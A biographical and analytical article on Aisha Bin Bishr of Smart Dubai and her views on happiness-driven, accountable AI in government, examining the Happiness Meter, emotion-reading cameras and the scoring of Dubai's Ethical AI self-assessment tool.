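# Aisha Bin Bishr on ethical, accountable and happiness-driven AI in government

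## Aisha Bin Bishr, her office and the record of her talks

Aisha bint Butti Bin Bishr is an Emirati specialist in digital government. From 2015 to 2020 she was director general of Smart Dubai (now Digital Dubai), the office responsible for the digital services of Dubai, one of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). While she led it, the office opened an artificial intelligence laboratory, collected people's ratings of public services through its Happiness Meter, and published a voluntary Ethical AI Toolkit for government and business. Since leaving, she has sat on company boards and spoken about these subjects at smart city conferences.

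Her main views on AI are that government should judge a technology by whether it makes people happier, that an AI system must be fair, explainable and accountable for people to trust it, and that voluntary guidance should come before fixed rules. Her fullest statement on accountability and voluntary guidance is *As the world tiptoes towards the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, a 2019 article under her byline in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. Most of her other surviving statements are much shorter.

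### Career and titles

Bin Bishr earned a doctorate in management, science, technology and innovation at Manchester Business School. She was an assistant undersecretary in charge of support services at the UAE Ministry of Labour, according to *Dr Aisha Butti Bin Bishr*, a speaker biography from MBRF, a Dubai knowledge foundation. She was then assistant director general of the Executive Office of Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the ruler of Dubai and the UAE's vice president and prime minister. The office is responsible for carrying out his plans for the city.

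In 2013, Sheikh Mohammed announced the smart city plan and a Higher Committee took charge of it. According to *Dr. Aisha Bint Butti Bin Bishr*, a biography from the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, Bin Bishr led the Smart Dubai task force from March 2014 until the permanent office opened.

Khaleej Times' *New laws to boost Dubai's Smart City project* (2015), a dispatch from the state news agency WAM, reports that Law No. 29 of 2015 created the Dubai Smart City Office and dissolved the earlier committees. Decree No. 37 named a board that included Bin Bishr, and Decree No. 38 made her director general. All three took effect on 26 November 2015.

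The end of her term is harder to date, but she probably left in the second half of 2020. In January of that year, a new law annulled the law of 2015 and turned the office into the Smart Dubai Department. Emirates 24/7 reported that the ruler would appoint the new department's director general by decree. Bin Bishr was evidently still in charge that summer, because Dubai Media Office's *Smart Dubai wins Best Smart City Innovation Impact Global at CFI Awards*, a press release of 30 June 2020, quotes her as director general. A Forbes Middle East biography dates her departure from the Dubai Council, a senior government body, to July 2020, but gives only the years 2015 to 2020 for her time at Smart Dubai.

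The property developer Emaar Development (2020) disclosed that its board had elected her vice-chairman on 17 December 2020. She was already a non-executive director of the company while running Smart Dubai, according to a speaker biography that the UN Statistics Division published in 2018. Emaar Development's *Integrated Annual Report 2022* still lists her as vice-chairman, but by 2025 press reports described her as a former vice-chairman. She has also been non-executive chairwoman of Shaffra, a company that began by selling virtual-world platforms to businesses, and a board member of a research park in Sharjah and of the University of Wollongong in Dubai.

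Sources contradict each other on these dates. Gulf News' *Emaar Development appoints new chairman* (December 2020) and Arabian Business' *Arab Power List 2021 Aisha Bin Bishr* (2021) still introduced her as director general of Smart Dubai, probably because both reused an old biography. Reports from Moscow in 2025 call her the former chief executive of a "Dubai Digital Development Agency", but no body in the laws has that name. The nearest match is the Dubai Digital Authority, which the ruler created in June 2021, after she had left. He placed Smart Dubai under it, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues law establishing Dubai Digital Authority*. Its first director general was Hamad Obaid Al Mansoori.

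The Sharjah research park, SRTIP, credits her with an "AI Roadmap and Ethics" of 2017, but in her own article she dates the AI laboratory to 2017 and the ethics guidelines to January 2019. Her date for the guidelines is better supported, because in November 2018 she was still describing a first draft of the principles and comparing it with a set that Google had published that year.

### What the office did and who set its goal

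Smart Dubai was mainly a planning and coordinating body. According to Khaleej Times's summary of the 2015 law, the office wrote the overall policy for information technology and smart government, supervised the changeover in other departments, approved joint projects and drew up indicators to measure progress. It could also propose changes to legislation. All government entities had to cooperate with it, but the chairman of the Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet, had the power to issue resolutions putting the law into effect.

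The Dubai Smart City Establishment, a sister body set up by Law No. 30 of 2015, did much of the operational work. It took over from an older e-government agency and supplied departments with shared systems for finance, procurement, staff records, email and archiving. Its later chief executive, Wesam Lootah, often appears beside Bin Bishr's successors in press releases. The name Smart Dubai can cover both bodies, so an achievement that a biography credits to her may have been as much the work of Lootah's staff.

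The law of 2020 added the exchange of data between the public and private sectors to the department's duties, as Gulf News' *Entity to facilitate Dubai's smart transformation* reported. A separate law, the Dubai Data Law of 2015, already governed the publication and exchange of government data. The department had to submit its plans and policies to the Executive Council for approval, so Bin Bishr talked about how to regulate AI as an official who could draft and recommend policies but not legislate.

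In Khaleej Times' *Ambitious roadmap for Dubai*, Bin Bishr put the office's programme at more than 137 initiatives and 1,129 smart services, under an agenda for 2017 to 2021. The projects included a plan to end the government's use of paper, a strategy for blockchain (a shared digital ledger), a single app for city services and a national digital identity. The programme also covered AI, and Smart Dubai opened an AI laboratory with IBM in 2017. The next year it held 20 workshops, which produced more than 100 possible uses of AI in Dubai's government. By 2019 it was working with other departments to develop 43 of these into concepts and pilots, in fields from policing to land development. These counts come from her office, and the concepts and pilots were not yet working services.

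The aim of making Dubai "the happiest city on earth" came from Sheikh Mohammed. The programme of the World Government Summit (now the World Governments Summit), a yearly meeting of officials and experts in Dubai, attributes the phrase to him in its entry for her 2017 session and credits his vision with setting the course for the Smart Dubai Office. The newspaper accounts of the 2015 and 2020 laws do not mention happiness. They describe efficient services, shared systems and, in the ruler's words of 2015, making Dubai the smartest city in the world. The office received the happiness goal as a political instruction in addition to its legal duties.

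Bin Bishr described it in the same way. Her 2019 article presents Smart Dubai as the government entity "tasked with" making Dubai the happiest city on Earth. So when she repeats the slogan, she is stating her assignment, which reveals little about her own opinions. Those may show more in how she interpreted the task, including how she thought technology related to happiness and what she thought could go wrong with AI.

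### Where she spoke

These are her main appearances with a known venue, and what remains of each.

- 2017, World Government Summit, Dubai. She had a session on how the city meant to become the happiest in the world. Only the programme entry survives. No session of hers from 2018 or later has come to light.
- 2018, SXSW, a technology, film and music festival in Austin, Texas. SXSW's *Aisha Bin Bishr, Dr* is a speaker profile with no session attached.
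- 2018, UN World Data Forum, Dubai. The organisers' speaker biography remains, without the text of a talk.
- November 2018, Google's Making AI conference, Amsterdam. She told a reporter from The National that a team at Smart Dubai was writing AI principles, and that technology was an "enabler" and not the goal. The source is a news report by Claire Corkery, in *How Dubai is striving to ensure artificial intelligence is 'ethical'*.
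- 8 March 2019, World Bank Group. She spoke about Dubai's digital transformation on International Women's Day, and gave an interview there with Zeina El Kaissi, Smart Dubai's head of emerging technology. Dante Disparte (2019), in *Smart Dubai, Building The Happiest City On Earth*, an admiring piece for Forbes, named SXSW as their next stop. That is the only evidence for a visit to the festival in 2019.
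- 30 April to 1 May 2019, AI Everything summit, Dubai. Smart Dubai was a partner of the organisers. The trade outlet Images RetailME carried a report in the style of a press release, with two quotations from her on the growth of AI and the UAE's lead in adopting it.
- About 2024, Dubai International Project Management Forum's *H.E. Dr. Aisha Bin Bishr*. This is a programme entry for a half-hour panel on the digital economy, with a biography and no remarks.
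- 6 June, almost certainly 2025, Global Digital Forum, Nizhny Novgorod, Russia. She described Dubai's experience to a panel on cities and their residents. Global Digital Forum's *Staying Smart in a Smart City*, the organisers' short report, has one quotation from her, on trust, inclusion and quality of life.
- 17 to 18 September 2025, BRICS Urban Future Forum, Moscow, a conference for cities in the BRICS group of emerging economies. MEA Tech Watch's *BRICS Urban Future Forum “Cloud City” Concludes in Moscow* (2025) is a press release with a summary of her remarks. Arab News' *MENA’s smart cities prioritizing well-being over gigahertz* (2025) adds an interview from the sidelines.

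Searches in English and Arabic have turned up no remarks by Bin Bishr at GITEX, Dubai's yearly technology fair, which is surprising because it would have been a natural place for the head of Smart Dubai to speak. By the December 2020 fair, other people were speaking for the office. Smart Dubai (2020) marked the fair's close with quotations from Lootah and another senior official, Al Nasser. Bin Bishr's latest dated remarks at any event are those from Moscow. None of the organisers seems to have published a full transcript, so it is hard to know the context of the sentences that reporters and press officers chose to quote.

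The Moscow summary comes closest to an outline of a talk. She described smart cities as developing in stages, in which they first put paperwork online, then joined their separate systems into one, and are now reorganising technology around people. She ended by saying that even the most advanced system cannot function without trust. The summary is two paragraphs long, in a release that also covers a humanoid robot and an award to the host city for its driverless tram.

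### How far the words are hers

A government press office usually drafts or edits its director general's quotations, and the 2019 record shows signs of this. In the quotation from the AI Everything summit, artificial intelligence "has grown into a bona-fide sector of its own" and the UAE "has long led the region" in embracing it. Her article for The National uses the same two phrases, with "vast" in place of "bona-fide". Both texts also give the same two forecasts for 2030, $15.7 trillion for the world economy and $122 billion for the UAE's. They most likely came from a common script. She put her name to it, so it is fair to hold her to the content, but the two texts count as one piece of evidence about her views, and the wording may not be hers.

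The interviews are less scripted but not very probing. The magazine Emirates Woman interviewed her after she had left office and asked about her background, Dubai's achievements and her advice to young people, but not about failed projects or residents' complaints. Corkery's report is somewhat more useful because it notes that Bin Bishr said her team's draft principles were "much aligned" with Google's but gave no details. Yet it also describes Dubai as "well ahead of the curve".

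Repetition over a long period is better evidence of what she believes, especially if it continues after she stopped speaking for the government. In Amsterdam in 2018 she said of Dubai, "we don't take technology as the end goal". In Moscow nearly seven years later she called technology "only a tool, not an end in itself" and said the test of an innovation was whether it made people happier. By then she had no happiness target to meet and no office to promote, so it is reasonable to think the idea was her own conviction. She had also widened the test to include inequality and resilience to climate change, which are not in the Amsterdam quotation. The Moscow wording comes from a press release, and Arab News printed the same sentences, so the two reports are not independent evidence of what she said on stage. Only the interview is new. In it she talked mostly about investment and argued that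 governments earn the private sector's trust by setting predictable rules and sharing risks fairly.

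## Happiness as the purpose of AI in government

Bin Bishr repeated the same steps of her case for happiness in interviews and speeches from 2017 to 2025, though she did not set out the case in any one talk or article. She argues that technology is a means to a happier life, and that AI can remove much of the frustration people feel when dealing with government. A government should therefore judge its AI by whether it makes people happier.

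She repeated the first of these ideas most often, usually with the word "enabler". She used it in Cities Today's *Towards the world's happiest city* (2017), in Amsterdam in 2018 and in a 2019 interview with *Accounting and Business*, the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA. In *Making smart cities human*, an undated interview with The Buzz Business, she said that people who work with developers easily forget that human beings get sick and have bad moods.

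She also had a practical reason for wanting residents to be happy, as happiness helps the city keep them. Eye of Riyadh's *Experts highlight role of cities in delivering happiness* (2017) covers a panel on the eve of that year's World Government Summit, where she said Dubai wanted the millions who call it home to keep doing so. Immigrants make up a little under 85% of Dubai's population, according to CNN, so a large share of residents could leave if they were unhappy there. She told CNN by email in 2017 that happier people benefit the city, which then benefits them in "a positive cycle".

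Her evidence that government frustrates people came from feedback sessions. In GovInsider's *How AI is powering Dubai's pursuit of happiness*, a 2018 interview, she said residents were "frustrated" at having to visit different websites for government business. SheThePeople quotes her describing a remedy in which people know which route to work avoids the traffic, renew a passport at the touch of a button and see their child's grades and medical reports on one screen. These examples all concern convenience. She did not mention people whom the government turns down for a licence or a benefit, who may be frustrated for a different reason.

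### Rashid, Dubai Now and the 40 hours

Her main example of AI in use was Rashid, an assistant launched in 2016 that Smart Dubai and the city's economy department built on IBM's Watson software. People who wanted to open a business could ask it about licences in ordinary language and immediately get an answer and a list of the documents to bring. Bin Bishr told GovInsider that Rashid would become a "personal concierge" that could book flights and cabs or find a school. Her office was still exploring whether Rashid could work across public and private services.

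She also pointed to Dubai Now, an app that since 2015 has let residents pay utility bills and police fines or book public hospital appointments. In 2018 her office was adding AI that would learn from a user's monthly transactions and recommend similar services. But the app saved residents from visiting many websites mainly by putting services in one place, which does not require AI. It offered more than 55 services in 2017, according to CNN, and more than 380 according to a photo caption in Bin Bishr's *Mira is a milestone* (2026), an opinion article for The National. The line under that article's headline is about keeping humans in control of their AI agents, a concern absent from her early talk of a concierge.

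The most concrete benefit Bin Bishr promised was time. She told Accounting and Business that ending the government's use of paper by 2021 would save US$350 million a year, and 40 hours a year for each person who uses government services. She gave no baseline for the 40 hours. Saving a full working week is plausible for someone who runs a company, but less so for a resident who renews a car registration once a year. She also did not say how much of the saving from ending paper use would come from AI.

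An Emirati official, Bin Taliah, has since made a more direct claim about AI and time, although it concerns the whole UAE. He told Euronews (2026) that AI had in some cases cut services from a working week to less than 10 minutes. If so, Bin Bishr was right that AI could remove a lot of friction. Whether this makes people happier depends on what she meant by happiness.

### What she meant by happiness

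An interviewer for Vice objected in 2017 that satisfaction with services is not a full measure of happiness. "We don't know today actually what is the definition of happiness," Bin Bishr replied. She said government was mainly responsible for basic needs, such as housing, well-designed streets and prompt services. It did not yet fully understand people's "cognitive and deeper needs", she said, but it wanted to discover them and change its policies to fit.

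In an email interview with OpenGov Asia from about the same time, she divided happiness into five needs:

- emotional needs, such as fun and joy
- basic needs, which she defined as easy and efficient access to services
- cognitive needs, meaning satisfaction with one's life
- deeper needs, for purpose and meaning
- enabling needs, which cover self-knowledge and outside conditions that affect happiness.

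The fullest definition of happiness that carries her name is in "Happy Cities in a Smart World", a chapter of the Global Happiness Council's *Global Happiness Policy Report 2018*. The council is a network of academics and officials, and Bin Bishr chaired its work on cities. According to Al Bawaba's *Smart Dubai Presents 'Happy Cities' Chapter in 'Global Happiness Policy Report'* (2018), she presented the chapter at a council meeting during the 2018 World Government Summit. The chapter uses the OECD's definition of happiness, which has three elements: how people evaluate their lives, what they feel at a given moment, and whether they have a sense of meaning and purpose. It adds the basic needs of city life, including simple and usable services, and treats trust, fairness and autonomy as "enablers" of happiness. A committee from several cities worked on the chapter, coordinated by Smart Dubai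 adviser Ali al-Azzawi, so the wording may not be hers, but the substance is close to what she told interviewers.

The chapter also describes a tool that officials could use to apply the last step of her argument, judging projects by happiness. Smart Dubai worked with Gallup and the University of Oxford on an index that linked the city's performance indicators to happiness, using data from more than 4,300 residents. From this it developed SHAPE, a questionnaire for project managers. SHAPE gives more weight to indicators that correlate strongly with happiness, allows for how quickly people get used to an improvement, and estimates the gain in happiness per dirham spent. Allowing for habit is sensible, since getting a licence in ten minutes may delight people the first time and seem normal by the third. But the weights are based on correlations, so they don't show that improving an indicator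 would make anyone happier. The case study also gives no example of a project that officials changed or dropped because of its score.

Bin Bishr's committee acknowledged that it had found few studies measuring well-being before and after a citywide change. It recommended a five-level scale of evidence from Nesta, a British innovation foundation. At level 2, an organisation has data showing a positive change but cannot confirm that it caused the change. If people's ratings rose after Dubai introduced an AI service, that would be level 2 evidence. Level 3 requires a control or comparison group.

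### The Happiness Meter and its 95% target

The Happiness Meter began as a request from the ruler, Sheikh Mohammed. Bin Bishr told Vice that he did not want to wait a year for each United Nations happiness report and asked for something he could see instantly. Her office had a prototype in October 2014. After using a service, a customer taps a happy, neutral or unhappy face on a tablet, website or app. Managers see the results in real time and can trace a run of unhappy votes to a particular service centre or website.

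Geray (2019), a member of Bin Bishr's office, reports in the case study *Smart Dubai Happiness Meter in Dubai, United Arab Emirates* that the system records each vote with the organisation, service, channel, time and sometimes location. Customers can add comments, and had left more than 650,000 by the end of 2018. They can also rate up to ten features, such as speed, ease of use and staff professionalism.

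The Happiness Meter is a customer satisfaction survey. Digital Dubai's *Happiness Meter* page labels the three choices "satisfied", "neutral" and "dissatisfied", and Bin Bishr told Accounting and Business that the Meter "measures customer satisfaction levels". A person can tap the happy face after a quick licence renewal and still be lonely or in debt. Of the three elements of happiness in the "Happy Cities" chapter, the Meter at best captures a little of the second, passing feeling, and does not measure life evaluation or purpose. "Happy Cities" credits the Meter's simplicity for its wide use, but warns that over-simplified systems may limit the quality of insights. It also names more direct measures, such as the Cantril ladder, on which people rate their own life between the worst and the best possible.

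By mid-2019 Bin Bishr was citing 22 million votes, a happiness score of over 90% at the end of 2018 and a target of 95% by the end of 2021. The score had hardly changed in its first years. Arabian Business' *Dubai scores 89% on happiness index for government services* reports an early result based on more than two million customers of 38 government bodies. The score was 90% in both 2017 and 2018, although Smart Dubai (2019) quoted Bin Bishr on a "significant boost to happiness scores".

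Some departments improved a great deal. The electricity and water authority rose from 83.49% in 2017 to 94.87% in 2018, and Dubai Police rose from 81.74% to 87.16%. Dubai Courts fell from 81.99% to 76.99%. This doesn't necessarily mean the courts got worse, because one side in a lawsuit usually loses and may be unhappy even with a good court.

It is also hard to tell what the citywide figure represents. Emirates 24/7's *DEWA, Dubai Police, Dubai Municipality top Smart Dubai's 'Happiness Meter'* reports 2017 scores in which the best large department was more than six points below the 90% that Bin Bishr was quoting for the city that year. Either the annual ranking used a different formula or other participants, most likely private companies, pulled the average up. One Islamic finance company scored 97.8% on 376,956 votes, more than the police received. In the annual formula, votes at service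 centres counted for 70%, and the "rate of interactions" with the Meter on digital channels counted for 30%. The quoted phrase may only be a clumsy way to describe digital votes, but if Smart Dubai meant it literally, an organisation could raise its happiness score just by getting more people to use the Meter.

No Meter score for 2021 has been found, so it is unclear whether Dubai met the target on time. Digital Dubai reports a score of 96% for 2023 and 92% for the whole period since 2015, based on 58 million votes. The score had therefore passed 95% by 2023 at the latest, three years after Bin Bishr left.

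A separate government survey put customer happiness lower in the target year, at 86.3% in 2021, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves Dubai Government Customer and Employee Happiness Indices scores*. Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves results of 2024 Dubai Government Customer and Employee* (2025) reports 93.8% for 2024. The survey uses a different method from the Meter, and its organisers changed that method in 2021, so these figures don't show whether Dubai met the Meter's target. Both systems show high and rising satisfaction with public services.

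Broader measures of happiness show different results. The UAE ranked 21st in the World Happiness Report in 2017, according to CNN, and 21st again in 2026, according to the UAE Government. In between, it fell to 26th in 2023, the year the Meter reached 96%. This is weak evidence against Smart Dubai's programme, because a country's rank also depends on how other countries do and Dubai is only one of seven emirates. Dubai's own survey of residents for 2024–25 was more favourable, with averages of 8.6 out of 10 for happiness and 8.72 for life satisfaction, according to Mayyeri's *Dubai's Eighth Social Survey Reveals Record Happiness Scores and Rising Social Cohesion*. None of these surveys can separate the effect of AI from that of wages, safety or rents.

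### Cameras that read customers' expressions

The Meter depends on people choosing to vote. In 2019 Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority (RTA) tried to measure happiness without asking anyone, by installing cameras at four of its customer centres. RTA's *Artificial intelligence to measure customer's happiness* (2019), a press release from March, describes cameras that take 30 frames a second at a range of up to seven metres. Software analyses customers' facial expressions before and after their transactions, without saving the images. It alerts managers by text message or email if a centre's rating falls below a set level.

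RTA's *Using AI-powered cameras to measure customers' happiness index* (2019), from August, gives the results for the first half of that year:

| Centre | Customers | Range of happiness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deira | 4,371 | 85.7% to 88.2% |
| Al Awir | 12,002 | 85.6% to 92.8% |
| Al Barsha | 4,657 | 86% to 89.2% |
| Umm Ramool | 5,446 | 85.7% to 92.3% |

RTA did not explain how the software turns an expression into a percentage, or what expression would score 86%. The ratings are close to RTA's 84% on the Happiness Meter for 2018, but that score covered a different period and more than these four centres. Comparing the cameras' readings with votes from the same customers on the same visit would have been a better check, but neither press release mentions such a comparison.

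The most serious doubt came from RTA's own executive director of customer happiness, Ahmed Mahboub, who cautioned that variations in the index were not due to the quality or speed of the service, since personal circumstances might be affecting a customer's expression. He probably meant that service is not always the cause, because if it never were, the index would be useless for managing a service centre. But the same press release ties the index to the level of service and describes alerts that let managers "rectify the situation". A manager who receives such an alert has no way to know whether customers are unhappy about a long queue or about something in their own lives.

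Comparing each customer's face on arrival and departure would help, because a private trouble would probably show in both. But the published ratings give only happiness levels, not changes during a visit. RTA also did not explain how the system would match customers' departures to their arrivals if it kept no images.

Research on emotion gives further reason to doubt that the cameras measure happiness. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a July 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, found that the way people express an emotion varies substantially across cultures and situations, and that similar facial movements can express different emotions. Dubai is home to more than 200 nationalities by Bin Bishr's own count, and people often smile at service counters out of politeness. The cameras may well detect smiles accurately, but the claim that they detect happiness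 is much stronger, and RTA published no error rate for it.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, RTA fitted the cameras with software to check whether visitors were wearing masks, and this time it did publish an accuracy figure, 99.1%, according to Dubai Media Office's *RTA uses artificial intelligence to monitor customers compliance with wearing masks*. Accuracy is easy to define for this task because a mask is either on or off. The change also meant that a system for judging the service became one for checking the customers. There was a good public health reason for this, but it shows how easily an agency can find new uses for cameras it has already installed.

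The cameras were RTA's project, not Bin Bishr's, but her own office was working along similar lines. In 2017 she spoke of plans to analyse residents' emotions, and Smart Dubai signed an agreement with the Japanese company Smartmedical to research software that infers emotion from the voice. The Accounting and Business interview of June 2019 also mentions a Smart Dubai facial recognition pilot to measure how happy people were at the end of a visit to a service centre. No results from that pilot have come to light.

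### Unfair decisions and people who cast no vote

Even a perfect measure of customers' happiness would not show whether a service was fair, because an unfair service can still please most of its users. Suppose an AI system screened applications for business licences, approving 95 out of every 100 within minutes and wrongly refusing the other five because of where the applicants were born. If all 100 applicants voted and only those five were unhappy, the service would score 95%, the target for 2021.

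The Meter would be poor at exposing this. Geray's list of recorded data does not include nationality, age or income, so officials could not see from the votes that the unhappy customers had something in common. The ten optional ratings include privacy and the appearance of the service centre, but not the fairness of the decision. An applicant who knew or suspected why he was refused could complain in a comment.

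People who never reach the counter or open the app cast no vote. They may not know a service exists, or they may have given up halfway through a form. A large number of votes does not make up for their absence. Emirates 24/7 reported that 8.82 million "users" voted in 2017, in a city of just over three million people, so many of these votes must have come from visitors or the same people voting repeatedly.

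Bin Bishr had a good answer to this point, because her office also ran surveys. She told OpenGov Asia about two "Happiness Snapshots", which covered about 2,000 and then 10,000 residents and used the Cantril ladder and questions on health, housing and education. The larger sample represented the city's demographic mix and could include people who had never used a Happiness Meter. Housing correlated strongly with happiness among Emiratis, and Smart Dubai began working with the government's housing agency to improve its services. In 2024 that agency had the highest customer happiness score of any agency. This is the best example of her method in practice, but it concerns citizens, who are a small minority of Dubai's population. She gave no comparable example for migrant workers.

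CNN put a more political objection to her in 2017. A Human Rights Watch researcher had called the UAE's happiness ministry "Orwellian", and human rights groups had criticised the country for detaining and prosecuting people who criticised the government. Bin Bishr replied that any action by a government body is meant to ensure better living standards and happier lives. Her reply does not answer the objection, which was about the government's treatment of its critics rather than its intentions. The criticism also matters for measurement, because where people are wary of criticising the authorities, some may tap the happy face out of caution. A survey by a government office could have the same problem.

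Her best reply to the fairness objection would be that it succeeds against the Meter but not against her idea of happiness. She told Vice that the Meter was "not the end of our story", and the "Happy Cities" chapter counts fairness among the things that make happiness possible. People who are treated unfairly tend to be unhappy, so a broad enough measure of happiness should reflect the unfairness. Her office's ethics guidelines also include fairness as a separate requirement, whatever customers feel. This defence is reasonable where people notice the unfairness, but it is weaker for AI, since an applicant may never learn why a system refused him, and in a citywide average a small gain for many people can hide a serious loss for a few.

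The wider test that Arab News reported from Moscow partly addresses this by adding inequality and climate resilience to happiness. The licensing system in the example would pass on happiness but fail on inequality. The resilience test covers the interests of people who have no vote today, because spending on flood defences may annoy current residents and mostly benefit later ones. But the three tests can conflict, and in the published remarks Bin Bishr did not say which should take priority.

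## Accountability and human oversight

Bin Bishr's case for AI ethics starts from Dubai's diverse population. In her 2019 article for The National, she wrote that in a city of more than 200 nationalities and ethnicities, any AI application had to be "completely ethical for all residents and visitors". She said voluntary guidelines would help businesses and government create systems that were "fair, interpretable, accountable and ultimately trusted". The word "ultimately" suggests that trust comes last, once people can see that a system is fair and that someone is responsible for it. She did not explain how anyone would check whether a system met these standards, or what residents could do if it treated them unfairly.

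Her 2018 remark that the draft principles were "much aligned" with Google's was even less specific. Google had published its seven principles after employees objected to its work on targeting for US drone strikes, as Corkery reported. It is hard to tell which of Google's ideas Dubai adopted, but the company had other chances to influence the text, since Smart Dubai consulted it on the toolkit and gave one of its executives a seat on the AI Ethics Advisory Board.

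Bin Bishr said very little about human oversight. Her 2019 article does not mention people checking, correcting or stopping an AI system. At the toolkit's launch she said regulators still had to learn how to oversee AI, but she meant supervision of the whole field, not an official's power to overrule a particular system. The detail on human oversight is all in documents her office issued.

### From four principles to detailed guidelines

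Smart Dubai launched the Ethical AI Toolkit on 8 January 2019 (Smart Dubai, 2019). It said it had consulted seven government bodies, including the health, transport and electricity authorities, and five companies: Microsoft, IBM, Google, Etisalat and PwC. It named no group representing residents, although Bin Bishr had given residents' diversity as the reason the guidelines were needed.

Song's *Case study of the U4SSC Guiding principles for artificial intelligence in cities* lists what each of the toolkit's four principles covers. Song works for the Dubai Digital Authority and wrote the study for a United Nations smart city initiative.

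- **Ethics:** AI systems should be fair, accountable, transparent and as explainable as technically possible.
- **Security:** they should be safe, secure and "controllable by humans", and unable to hurt, destroy or deceive people autonomously.
- **Humanity:** they should have human values and benefit society, and there should be a plan for a future with increasingly intelligent systems.
- **Inclusiveness:** the world should govern AI together and share its benefits, and AI systems should respect privacy and promote freedom and dignity.

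The office's clearest commitment to human oversight, "controllable by humans", remained a single line. According to Smart Dubai's *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics*, the detailed guidelines expand only on the first principle, ethics. The self-assessment tool has one part each for fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability, but none for human control. The accountability guidelines do cover some forms of oversight, such as appeals.

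The UAE government's *AI Ethics* (2022) has the most detailed wording on these points. The federal government issued it about two years after Bin Bishr left, but Song reports that the federal AI office produced it with Dubai's AI Lab and with reference to Dubai's guidelines. GCC LexAI's *Smart Dubai AI Ethics Principles and Guidelines*, a machine-written summary of the Dubai text, lists the same main provisions on accountability, appeals, opting out and tracing. The details below come from the federal version and may differ from what Smart Dubai issued in 2019.

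The guidelines apply to significant decisions, which include any decision that could seriously affect one person's circumstances or choices, such as making an employee redundant. Many small decisions can also be significant together, as when a popular website's software chooses what millions of people see. Critical decisions, such as a verdict that could lead to a life sentence, have especially high stakes. A system can fall under the guidelines even if a person makes the final decision, as when software recommends a ruling to a judge in a small claims court.

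Under the guidelines, the people who design, develop and deploy an AI system share responsibility for its outcomes, and the system itself is never responsible. A department could not excuse a wrong refusal by saying that the computer had decided. But the guidelines have no rule for dividing responsibility. If a border force buys facial recognition software and it identifies the wrong traveller, the supplier can blame the way the officers used it and the officers can blame the software. The only safeguard is a recommendation that organisations consider naming individuals to investigate and put right any harm.

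How strongly the guidelines recommend each safeguard matters, because "should" is a stronger recommendation than "should consider", and "could consider" is weaker still.

| Safeguard | Wording |
|---|---|
| Telling people that an AI system made a significant decision about them | should |
| A procedure for challenging the decision | should |
| Human reviewers who can overturn it | should consider |
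| A way to opt out of significant automated decisions | should consider |
| The ability to trace the main factors behind a decision | should consider |
| Access to the reasoning, on request | should consider |
| An investigation of the whole system after enough complaints | could consider |
| An outside audit of systems used for critical decisions | should |

The guidelines strongly recommend an appeal procedure, but they give weaker recommendations for most of what would make an appeal effective. In the invented example from the discussion of happiness scores, a licensing system refused five applicants because of where they were born. An operator that followed only the "should" guidelines on appeals would tell them that AI had made the decision and let them challenge it. But the reviewer might not be a person, and if nobody had built in a way to trace decisions, might see only a normal application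 and an unexplained refusal.

A good reviewer who handles each appeal separately could still miss the pattern. The guidelines' idea of a "crowd challenge", in which a certain number of complaints leads to an investigation of the whole process, would deal with this well, but its wording is the weakest of any safeguard in the table.

In one of the guidelines' examples, a bank offers human review of automated loan decisions but requires customers to justify their challenge on a form, partly to deter those without good reason. This makes appealing harder, and a customer who does not know why the bank refused him may struggle to fill in the form. Another example, more useful for a city like Dubai, describes a hiring tool that is trained on a company's existing employees and learns to filter applicants by name and nationality. The company could have discovered this through testing.

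The federal text also goes further than Dubai's single line on human control. Designated people should be able to override systems that seriously affect lives, or reverse their decisions. For life-and-death decisions, one guideline recommends that a human operator verify the result, while another rules out delegating such decisions to AI.

### How the self-assessment score works

An organisation using Smart Dubai's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool* describes its AI system and classifies the system's decisions as non-significant, significant or critical, which determines which guidelines apply. It then assesses its own performance on each guideline, notes what it has done to reduce the risks and gets a result. According to the document, the guidelines are recommended, not compulsory, and use of the tool "will not be audited, checked or regulated during this time".

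The tool's results page, also from Smart Dubai, explains the scoring. An organisation gets 1 point for each guideline it says it fully meets, 0.7 for each it partly meets, and 0 for each it does not meet. The tool multiplies these points by a weight, which is higher for "should" guidelines than for "should consider" ones. The final score is the weighted total as a percentage of the maximum possible for the guidelines that apply. A score above 70% is "decent", 50% to 70% is moderate, and below 50% means the organisation should do more before going ahead.

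The page does not give the weights. Suppose they are 2 and 1, and a department uses five guidelines to assess the licensing system. (The real tool has many more.)

| Guideline | Strength | Performance | Points earned | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the data for bias | should | full | 2 | 2 |
| Tell applicants that AI made the decision | should | full | 2 | 2 |
| Check quality as strictly as for a human official | should | full | 2 | 2 |
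| Let applicants challenge a refusal | should | none | 0 | 2 |
| Make decisions traceable | should consider | full | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **7** | **9** |

The department scores 7/9, or 78%, which is decent, although a refused applicant has no way to appeal. Changing the weights makes little difference. If a "should" guideline counts *w* times as much as a "should consider" guideline, the score is (3*w* + 1)/(4*w* + 1), which falls as *w* grows but stays above 75%.

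The tool shows an alert for any applicable "should" guideline on which the organisation has taken no measures, and Smart Dubai advises fixing such gaps before going ahead. In this case the alert is much more informative than the percentage. But the advice is not binding, and a press release that gives only the percentage would leave out the alert.

An organisation that partly meets every guideline scores exactly 70%, whatever the weights. If it fully meets just one of them, its score rises above 70%, which counts as decent. It would probably see no alerts, since it has taken some measures on every guideline. The organisation also decides for itself what counts as "partial".

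The scoring also gives "not applicable" a 0, the same as "none". Unless the tool removes that guideline from the possible total, honestly answering that a guideline doesn't apply lowers the score as much as failing to follow it. This may tempt people to claim partial compliance instead.

Smart Dubai warns that even a score of 100% means only that a system meets a minimal set of guidelines, not that it is fully ethical. This warning is sensible, and much more modest than Bin Bishr's aim of making every application "completely ethical" for everyone in the city.

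### Who used it

After about a year, organisations had used the tool on 18 AI projects, according to Smart Dubai (2020). Fifteen were from RTA, the transport authority, which was the first government body to adopt the toolkit and made it mandatory for all its AI systems. The other three were AI Lab projects with other agencies: a system to detect when emergency room patients are getting worse, a school finder, and software that rates the risk of customs declarations. Assessment matters most for projects like the emergency room system, which could affect whether a patient lives.

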